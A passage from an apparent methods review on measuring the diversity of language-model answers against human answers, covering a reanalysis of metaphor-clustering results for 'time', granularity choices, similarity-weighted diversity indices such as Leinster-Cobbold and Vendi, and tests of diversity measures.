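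In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues published a reanalysis. They asked 15 models, most of them newer, for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, such as love, food and the internet. They collected 50 answers per model on each topic, for a total of 750 per topic. They also examined 2,150 answers about time that Jiang and colleagues had shared, which came from 43 open-weight models, meaning models anyone can download. The 25 models on the original chart also included closed models such as GPT-4o, so the reanalysis didn't test exactly the same set.

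### How many clusters each method finds

A two-dimensional chart can hide clusters because it leaves out most of the variation between embeddings. In the 2,150 shared answers, the first two directions capture only about 18% of that variation. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore represented each answer with 128 numbers and clustered the answers using HDBSCAN, a mixture model and spectral clustering. The mixture model treats the answers as overlapping clouds and chooses the number of clouds that fits best, with a penalty for each extra one. Spectral clustering links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting network into groups with few links between them.

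| Method | Twelve topics, 750 new answers each | Time, 750 new answers | Time, all 2,150 shared answers | Time, samples of 750 shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

The same 2,150 answers form 4, 5 or 42 clusters, depending on the method. (The mixture model gives 44 if each embedding has 256 numbers.) The count also depends on the settings. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 to 50, the median number of clusters across their twelve topics fell from 32.5 to 4.

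Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that all three methods contradict the two-cluster description. On the full pools at their main settings, all three do, but the evidence from HDBSCAN and spectral clustering is fragile. In the last column, where each sample contains the answers of 15 models to match the size of the new pool, both methods give counts close to two. With a minimum cluster size of 50, HDBSCAN also finds exactly two clusters in all 2,150 shared answers. They attribute the low counts to embeddings that separate the older answers less clearly, which makes neighbouring clusters merge.

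The mixture model's cluster count is never close to two, but the model can split one idea into several clusters if models word it differently. About nine in ten of the shared answers mention a river, so many of the 42 clusters probably contain mostly river answers. Therefore, neither 4 nor 42 is a count of metaphors.

### What each answer compares time to

A more direct test uses no embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues recorded each answer's vehicle, which is the thing a metaphor compares its subject to. In "time is a river", the vehicle is the river. They labelled 15 of the new answers by hand as examples, and Claude Fable 5 labelled all the others in batches, adding a new vehicle whenever no existing one fitted. Merging duplicates such as "scroll" and "book" left 37 vehicles in the new answers and 144 in the shared ones.

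To check the labels, a separate instance of the same model labelled 100 answers from each pool without seeing the first labels. Allowing for synonyms, the main vehicle it identified matched one of the original labels for all 100 new answers and 96 of the shared ones. Because this check compares the model with itself, it would miss any error that both instances make. But the vehicle of a metaphor is usually plain from the text, like the names of scientists and poets, on which Kirsten and colleagues' coders almost always agreed.

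An answer can contain several vehicles, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Vehicle | Share of the 750 new answers | Share of the 2,150 shared answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Jiang and colleagues were right that one metaphor dominates, and Schaeffer and colleagues agree. But weaving isn't a clear second in either pool. The closed models missing from the shared answers may have used weaving more often, so the original pool could have had a larger weaving cluster. Checking this would require labels for those 1,250 answers.

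Time was also a favourable example because answers about it were unusually concentrated. In a separate analysis, Claude Fable 5 assigned one main idea to each of 100 new answers per topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. The effective number of ideas was 1.63 for time and 4.90 for nature. Only answers about change were more concentrated than those about time on these measures.

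The vehicle is only one possible level of grouping. Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded the point each answer uses its vehicle to make about time, for example that no moment can be kept. The new answers use the river to make 49 different points, with an effective number of about 15. Counting these points would show considerable variety among answers that count as one metaphor when grouped by vehicle.

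### Answers that list several metaphors

The prompt asked for a single metaphor, but 132 of the 750 new answers gave a list, often presented as a choice of metaphors for different moods. Another 617 gave one metaphor, and the remaining answer made a comparison but said nothing about time that the labelling rules covered. The lists make up less than a fifth of the answers but contain 612 metaphors, nearly as many as the single-metaphor answers.

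Schaeffer and colleagues report an effective number of metaphors of 6.23 when every metaphor counts and 1.86 when they drop the lists. Readers can also use the published counts to give every answer equal weight or to count only each answer's first idea, two of the options described earlier for answers with several ideas.

| What the researcher counts | River's share | Second most common vehicle | Effective number of vehicles |
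|---|---|---|---|
| Every metaphor | 49.1% | Sculptor, 11.2% | 6.23 |
| Every metaphor, with equal weight for each answer | about 72% | Pickpocket, about 7% | about 3 |
| The first metaphor in each answer | 76.1% | Sculptor, 8.5% | about 2.5 |
| Only answers with one metaphor | 85.1% | Pickpocket, 5.2% | 1.86 |

(The second row assumes that all the lists are equally long. The effective numbers treat the rarest vehicles as a single group, so counting each separately would raise them somewhat.)

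Every row uses the same answers and vehicle labels, but the effective number in the first row is more than three times that in the last. Most of the rare vehicles come from the lists, and 26 of the 37 never occur outside them. Weaving also appears mostly in lists, 78 times out of 102.

An effective number of 1.86 doesn't confirm the two-cluster description, because a value near 2 can arise without two large groups, as in the earlier example of 87 matching answers and 13 unique ones. Among the 617 single-metaphor answers, 525 use a river, 32 a pickpocket, 24 a weaver and 22 a sculptor. Merging weavers, sculptors and calligraphers into one group of makers would account for only about 8% of these answers.

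Dropping the lists also changes which models the pool represents. Three Gemini models wrote 125 of the 132 lists, and the five OpenAI models wrote none. Each Gemini model answered with a list more than 80% of the time, so almost all the single-metaphor answers come from the other twelve models. The figure of 1.86 therefore provides little information about the Gemini models.

In the shared answers, a single model has an even greater effect. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote brainstorming lists, and its 50 answers contain 36.8% of the metaphors in the pool, about 26 per answer. Removing it and keeping the other 42 models lowers the effective number of vehicles from 7.11 to 2.05.

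This also affects which pool looks more varied. When every metaphor counts, the shared answers have a higher effective number than the new ones, 7.11 against 6.23. But among answers with only one vehicle, river accounts for 92.0% of the shared answers and 85.1% of the new ones, so the shared pool looks narrower. The comparison is rough because the two pools came from slightly different prompts ("involving time" and "about time") and their labels were developed separately.

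The best way to count depends on the question. A user who receives a list sees more metaphors, so every item matters to someone studying what models show their users. In a comparison with people who each write one metaphor, counting whole lists would include several metaphors per model answer but only one per person. Using only the first metaphor from each answer would avoid this imbalance and keep all 15 models in the comparison.

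### How similar different ideas already are

Jiang and colleagues' broader result depends on what level of similarity counts as high. Their baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. An average above 0.8 looks extreme by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.11 for pairs of answers to different requests, and only about one pair in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

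They object that this baseline is too easy to beat. One request was for a blurb about an invented religion, and another was about what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Two people who each answered one of these requests would also write very different texts. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary, so they would be more similar than answers to different requests, even if they expressed different ideas.

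Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They used the shared responses from 43 models and identified different ideas in two ways:

- For 50 requests, they clustered the embeddings and paired answers from different clusters.
- For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and assigned every answer a core idea. They then paired answers with different ideas.

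| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not reported | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row comes from a test of min-p, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Much of the similarity they measured therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it does.

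The size of that remainder is uncertain because the rows differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues compared answers from the same model, while the different-idea pairs could come from any two of the 43 models, so a shared style may account for some of the extra similarity. But the 61.2% may not be a share of individual pairs, although Jiang and colleagues describe it that way. In their corresponding chart for ordinary sampling, they count requests by the average similarity of each request's answers. If the 61.2% is also a share of requests, the closest equivalents are the shares of requests whose typical different-idea similarity exceeds 0.8, which are 22% with clusters and 7% with labels. The remaining effect would then be larger than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate.

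The new baseline also depends on how finely a researcher groups the answers. If one idea is split into several groups, pairs that express the same idea count as different, which tends to raise the baseline. For 34 of the 50 requests, HDBSCAN gave unusable results, so the researchers used spectral clustering with five clusters instead. But the choice of five mattered little, since the median similarity was 0.715 with three clusters and 0.728 with eight.

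Even with a better baseline, similarity is a weak guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair of answers labelled with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair labelled with different ideas only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore group many answers that express different ideas and separate many that express the same one.

Jiang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't need a threshold. They picked the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. At the other extreme, Schaeffer and colleagues add, 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 models. Eight lies between the two, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied writers.

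### Rewording the prompt

Because answers remained similar under min-p, Jiang and colleagues argued that developers need to preserve variety during training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampling method can't represent everything a user or provider might try, and they disputed that min-p increases variety. To test an alternative, they reworded the prompts for all twelve topics and again collected 50 answers from each of the 15 models.

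The strongest rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery who avoided clichés. With this prompt, the effective rank of the pooled answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank is the exponential of entropy, calculated over the directions in which embeddings vary instead of over groups of answers. Longer answers can't explain the increase, since the poet prompt made answers about 26% shorter.

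The number of ideas rose far less. When Claude Fable 5 labelled samples of 100 answers for each topic, the average effective number of ideas was 3.34 with the original prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%. The rewording evidently made the models' most common metaphors less frequent, but it isn't clear how many new ones replaced them.

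The labelling rules may have hidden some of the new ideas. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it, and the remaining answers went into an unclassifiable group. That group grew from 20% of the answers with the original prompt to roughly 40% with the poet prompt. The true increase in ideas is much larger if many of these answers contain unusual metaphors that occur once or twice, but not if they are merely vague. "Other" categories and HDBSCAN's noise create the same problem, which is greatest here for the poet prompt because it was designed to produce unusual answers.

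### The missing human answers

People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, around 500 BC. A model that repeatedly uses the river may have a narrower range of metaphors than people do, or it may be reproducing a common human habit. Neither study reports human answers to the same prompts, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect new human answers in a small pilot with three prompts on a crowdsourcing site, but they discarded the submissions because they suspected that models had written most of them. A reliable pool would need attention checks and some record of how each participant produced the text.

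*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people on the same prompts in several languages. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Answers from most pairs of different models were also more similar than answers from different people. Basque was the exception, with human answers significantly more alike than the models'.

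This is better evidence than either side of the metaphor dispute offers that models give a narrower range of answers than people do. But these are average similarities, so a shared style or greater length could account for part of the gap. We also can't tell from them how many people would choose a river. If about 80% did, the models' preference for it would be ordinary, but if only 20% did, the models would be far more concentrated on one metaphor than people are, however many clusters an algorithm found.

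## Choosing, checking and reporting the granularity

When Schaeffer and colleagues sort metaphors for time by vehicle, most fall into one group, the river, but those river answers split into 49 groups when sorted by the point each one makes. Both counts are defensible, so a researcher has to decide what to report. They can choose the granularity that suits the purpose of the comparison, report spread at many levels, or skip grouping and weight each pair of answers by its similarity. Each option still requires a judgment about which differences matter.

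### Letting the purpose decide

Someone looking for gift ideas gains little from a second suggestion of a scented candle, so all candles can go in one group, as functional equivalence would suggest. A survey analyst counting how many people oppose a policy can ignore their wording and perhaps their reasons. A historian of metaphor has to put "time is a thief" and "time is a river" in separate groups, even if both answers lament that life is short.

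Rios-Sialer (2026) builds a formal framework on this view in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*. An evaluator first lists the "structures" that matter, which can be any features that a text has to a degree between 0 and 1. Diversity is defined only relative to that list. For example, "Man bites dog" is close to "Dog bites man" in syntax, but closer in meaning to a Spanish sentence saying that someone is crazy.

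To demonstrate the framework, Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write 201 short love stories about a nurse. Three other models judged whether the nurse was male or female and whether the couple was same-sex or different-sex. The average scores were 0.73 for a female nurse, 0.02 for a male nurse, 0.99 for a different-sex couple and 0 for a same-sex couple. Differences in plot or setting didn't count because the models scored only these features. That suits a study of gender bias, but a study of plots would need to score other features.

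Rios-Sialer also converts such averages into shares and calculates an effective number of structures. The structures overlap, so this isn't an effective number of groups. When the story had to begin with "the nurse and her partner" at the altar, on average 99% of the scores for a female nurse and a different-sex couple were positive, so the stories were nearly identical on all four features. The published averages still give an effective number of about 2.1, the same as for stories with no set opening, because each story has two of the features. Grouping the stories by their combination of features would give an effective number close to 1.

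A purpose narrows the choice of granularity but rarely settles it. The shopper might want to see both a beeswax candle and an electric one, which would mean grouping them separately, and the historian has to decide whether a stream counts as a river. A researcher who has already seen the results could also pick a purpose that justifies the granularity with the most striking gap between human and model spread. Writing down the purpose beforehand, along with some borderline pairs and how to treat them, makes this harder to do.

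### Reporting spread over a range of thresholds

Kompaneets (2026), in *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text*, calls a clustering threshold a "measurement-resolution parameter". At a low threshold, separate ideas are grouped into one cluster.

Kompaneets also claims to prove that no single score of a certain type can satisfy more than one of three requirements: stability under paraphrasing, reliable rankings, and comparability between encoders. Part of the proof relies on how particular scores performed on a benchmark, so it is weaker than a general impossibility result. But the dependence on the threshold is reason enough to report more than one level of granularity.

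A researcher can group the human and model answers together at perhaps 20 thresholds, then plot each pool's effective number against the threshold. If the groupings are nested, neither curve can fall as the threshold rises. The pools should be the same size, because at the highest thresholds the curves mostly reflect the number of answers.

In an invented example, eight people give four ideas, and the two people who give each idea use identical words. A model gives two ideas, each worded in four ways. The similarity is 0.40 between the people's ideas, 0.75 between the model's paraphrases of the same idea and 0.50 between its two ideas. Human and model answers are too dissimilar to link at any threshold shown.

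| Threshold | Effective number, people | Effective number, model | More varied side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 8 | Model |
| 0.60 | 4 | 2 | People |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 | People |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The curves cross at 0.75. To interpret the crossing, the researcher should read the answers that merge there. Here they are paraphrases, so the model's lead at higher thresholds is only in wording. If they had expressed different ideas, it would have been a lead in ideas. When the curves don't cross within the range that suits the purpose, the ranking doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though it may still depend on the encoder.

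A uniform style makes a model's answers more similar, so the same threshold can group them more coarsely than people's. Suppose both sources give the same four ideas equally often, but the people's ideas merge when the similarity threshold falls to 0.40 and the model's merge at 0.60. At a threshold of 0.50, the people have four groups and the model has one. The people's answers appear more varied at every threshold between 0.40 and 0.60, and because the two curves never cross, a researcher who only checks for a crossing will miss the problem.

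Readers can help detect such a shift by labelling a sample of answer pairs from each pool as the same idea or different ideas. The researcher then finds the threshold that best separates the two kinds of pair in each pool. If it is 0.45 for people and 0.65 for the model, comparing the pools at those thresholds is fairer than comparing both at 0.55. These thresholds are based on judgments of meaning, whereas using each pool's median distance as its threshold would erase real differences between the pools. Measuring overlap also requires labelled pairs of one human and one model answer, because the thresholds for the separate pools don't determine when such a pair matches. Researchers can also look for a shift by rephrasing every answer in one style.

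### Replacing groups with degrees of similarity

Grouping answers requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair is equivalent. For example, "stream" must count either as the same metaphor as "river" or as one that differs from it as much as "thief" does. Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure diversity by counting species, because six species of barnacle count as being just as diverse as six completely different animals.

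In *Measuring diversity* (2012), Leinster and Cobbold solve this by giving every pair of species a similarity Zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. For answers, let pᵢ be the share of the pool that gives answer i. The "ordinariness" of that answer is its average similarity to an answer picked at random from the pool:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The diversity of order q is then

D_q = (Σ pᵢ oᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

As with Hill numbers, q controls how much rare answers count, and q = 1 has its own formula, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln oᵢ). This is the formula for the effective number of groups, except that the logarithm uses the ordinariness of an answer, oᵢ, instead of the share of its group.

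At order 2, the diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two randomly picked answers. It is closely related to an older measure, Rao's quadratic entropy, which is their average dissimilarity:

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ (1 − Zᵢⱼ)

The order-2 diversity is therefore 1/(1 − Q). *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that two communities with equal Hill numbers can have different values of Q, because one may contain more similar species. Many comparisons of people and models use the average distance between embeddings, which is almost the same as Q. The only difference is that Q includes the zero distance between each answer and itself.

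Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, instead put the pairwise similarities of n answers in an n × n matrix, divide every entry by n, and calculate the matrix's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are non-negative, add up to 1, and show how evenly the answers spread over independent directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy.

Both methods include ordinary groups as a special case. Suppose two people answer "sleep" and one answers "read", and the researcher allows only similarities of 0 and 1:

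| | Sleep | Sleep | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sleep | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Read | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinariness is 2/3 for each "sleep" and 1/3 for "read", so the order-1 diversity is 1.89. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the Vendi score is also 1.89. Both equal the effective number for groups of two and one. With any number of groups, each group gives one eigenvalue equal to its share of the answers, and the rest are zero.

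With graded similarities, the researcher no longer chooses group boundaries but has to choose the values between 0 and 1. In the earlier spare-hour example, people gave five ideas in a single theme, while the model gave two ideas in different themes. Let the similarity be 1 for the same idea, 0 for different themes and z for different ideas in the same theme. The order-1 diversities are:

| Similarity z | People | Model | More varied side |
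|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (grouping by idea) | 4.56 | 1.89 | People |
| 0.2 | 2.61 | 1.89 | People |
| 0.4 | 1.85 | 1.89 | Model |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.89 | Model |
| 1 (grouping by theme) | 1 | 1.89 | Model |

The ranking reverses at a similarity of about 0.39, and the answers don't show whether sleeping and reading are more or less similar than that. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) suggests similarities of 0.8 for species in the same genus and 0.5 for those in the same family, but only as an example of what a researcher might use without better data.

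Researchers who use a formula for similarity still have to choose the granularity. Leinster and Cobbold convert a distance d into a similarity with e^(−ud), where u is a constant. Two answers at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.61 if u is 1, but less than 0.01 if u is 10. Raising u therefore makes answers count as more distinct, much as raising a similarity threshold does.

The choice also affects results on real data. *Entropy and Diversity* compares butterflies in the canopy of a rainforest with those in the understorey, first treating all species as completely different and then counting related species as similar. Counting related species as similar reduces the understorey's diversity less than the canopy's, because the understorey has fewer large populations of different species from the same genus.

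Using raw cosine similarities can give absurdly low diversities. The 200 student product ideas in Terwiesch and colleagues' study had an average similarity of 0.221, which gives an order-2 diversity of about 4.4, as if there were only four or five distinct ideas. GPT-4's 100 zero-shot ideas had an average similarity of 0.414, which gives a diversity of about 2.4. If even unrelated ideas have a cosine similarity of 0.22, the order-2 diversity can't exceed about 4.5, however many ideas there are. The researcher therefore first has to rescale the similarities so that unrelated answers score close to 0, which also affects the granularity.

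Researchers who agree on every similarity can still get different results if they use different diversity measures. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have an order-1 diversity of 1.33 under Leinster and Cobbold's formula but a Vendi score of 1.75. The Vendi score also depends on how features combine. Suppose one pool is half sad river metaphors and half funny thief metaphors, while a second is split equally among sad river, funny river, sad thief and funny thief metaphors. If sharing one feature gives a similarity of 0.5, Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2 for both pools, while the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 2.83 for the second. Friedman and Dieng consider this sensitivity an advantage. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions of other orders, so researchers also have to choose how much rare answers count.

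Similarity weighting still reduces the harm from artificial boundaries between types, as Leinster and Meckes point out. If a stream has a similarity of 0.9 to a river, whether it gets its own category hardly changes the result.

### Testing diversity measures against known differences

A researcher can test a measure on sets of answers whose relative diversity is already known. In an early test of this kind, described in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, making the content as varied as possible. Each worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times, which gave a second set with varied wording but similar content.

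For each of three writing tasks, they collected 100 sets of each kind. Ten other people rated the diversity of every set from 1 to 5. Tevet and Berant then calculated how well these ratings and various automatic measures correlated with the kind of set:

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
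| Average similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

These are rank correlations with a two-valued variable, so even a measure that separated the sets perfectly would score only about 0.87 if few scores were tied. Human raters therefore came close to the maximum for story endings. Embeddings did better than counts of word sequences but worse than the raters.

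The ranking of the measures changed when Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead. Measuring distinct word sequences then tracked temperature at least as well as any other measure, and better than human judgments did. They infer that temperature mainly changes a text's form and affects its content less.

Their content test compares two extremes, five different responses and five versions of one response, so it can't show whether a measure would put a stream and a river in the same group. People wrote all the sets, so a measure could pass the test and still treat human and model answers differently.

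Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested 12 measures on sets of four model-written sentences. They used GPT-4o's ratings to decide which of two sets was more diverse. On their main dataset, embedding measures agreed with GPT-4o on 72% to 81% of the pairs of sets, and measures based on word sequences on 48% to 74%. Five human judges agreed with GPT-4o on an average of 80.6% of 70 pairs. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.45), so the standard is uncertain. The main test also left out pairs that GPT-4o rated almost equally, which would have been the hardest to rank.

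Some of their published averages show how a measure can do well overall but fail on a simple case. One type of set had two sentences and a paraphrase of each, so the effective number of meanings was 2. Another had three versions of one sentence and one version of another, which gives 1.75. Chamfer distance, the average distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour, was among the best measures overall, but it ranked these two types in the wrong order, scoring the first at 3.1 and the second at 9.5. The distances in the first type are all small because every sentence has a close paraphrase, whereas the sentence without a paraphrase in the second type raises the average. The score based on average similarity ranked the two types correctly, at 20.0 and 17.5.

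Poor answers can also distort the results. In pilot tests, Tevet and Berant noticed that people gave low diversity ratings to poor-quality sets, so they told raters to ignore quality. Automatic measures tend to overrate the diversity of poor answers. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala found that nonsensical sentences scored 42.0 on the diversity measure based on average similarity, compared with 26.8 for sensible ones. A few respondents who type nonsense could therefore raise a human pool's automatic diversity score while lowering the rating a reader would give it.

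In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, the most extensive test so far, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on artificial data and on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each series of five collections varied one of three things: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how different the topics were. No measure responded to only one of these changes. On the Wikipedia sentences, Graph Entropy, a network-based measure, had the highest average rank correlation with the correct order, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

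Su and colleagues advise against average pairwise distance, the most common embedding measure, because several alternatives did better on all three changes. This casts some doubt on comparisons of people and models that use it. However, its performance varied considerably with the encoder, and typical pools of survey answers are far smaller than 10,000. The correct order also depends on Wikipedia's topics, which are one choice of granularity. Two sentences about prisons count as the same category even if they state unrelated facts, so measures that follow topics score better, and the test can't show whether topics are the right level for another purpose.

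### Checking errors separately for people and models

Grouping the human and model answers together, in mixed order and with their source hidden, reduces bias but can't rule it out, so the researcher also needs to measure the errors.

A wrong merge puts answers with different ideas in the same group and makes a pool look less varied, while a wrong split separates answers with the same idea and makes the pool look more varied. An overall accuracy score counts both errors together, even though they have opposite effects.

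Suppose people and a model each give 16 answers, and each pool contains four ideas that occur four times each. The true effective number of ideas is 4 in both pools. The grouping software splits each human idea into two groups of two answers because people's styles vary. It also merges two of the model's ideas because they share a style.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Groups found | eight groups of 2 | 8, 4, 4 |
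| Wrong splits, out of 24 same-idea pairs | 16 (67%) | 0 |
| Wrong merges, out of 96 different-idea pairs | 0 | 16 (17%) |
| Correct decisions, out of 120 pairs | 104 (87%) | 104 (87%) |
| Measured effective number | 8 | 2.83 |

The software is 87% accurate on both pools, but it makes people look almost three times as varied as the model when their actual spread is the same. Readers could see this problem from the separate error rates, but most would miss it if they were given only the accuracy.

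To estimate these rates, readers can label a sample of pairs as the same idea or different ideas without seeing the software's decision. The sample should include pairs of human answers, pairs of model answers and mixed pairs, since errors on mixed pairs affect the overlap. Most randomly chosen pairs express different ideas, so the researcher should sample separately from the pairs the software merged and the pairs it separated, then weight the results to match the full pool. With 100 labelled pairs of one kind, an observed error rate of 10% has a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. That margin assumes the pairs are independent, so it is somewhat too narrow when the same answer appears in several pairs.

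Error rates for pairs can't be converted directly into a corrected effective number. In the example, all 16 wrong merges come from a single decision to join two of the model's ideas, but 16 wrong merges scattered over a larger pool could have a very different effect. The researcher can instead have people sort a random sample of answers from both sources, then calculate each source's effective number in that sample under the human and automatic groupings. If people and the model rank differently under the two groupings, the researcher shouldn't rely on the automatic result to compare them.
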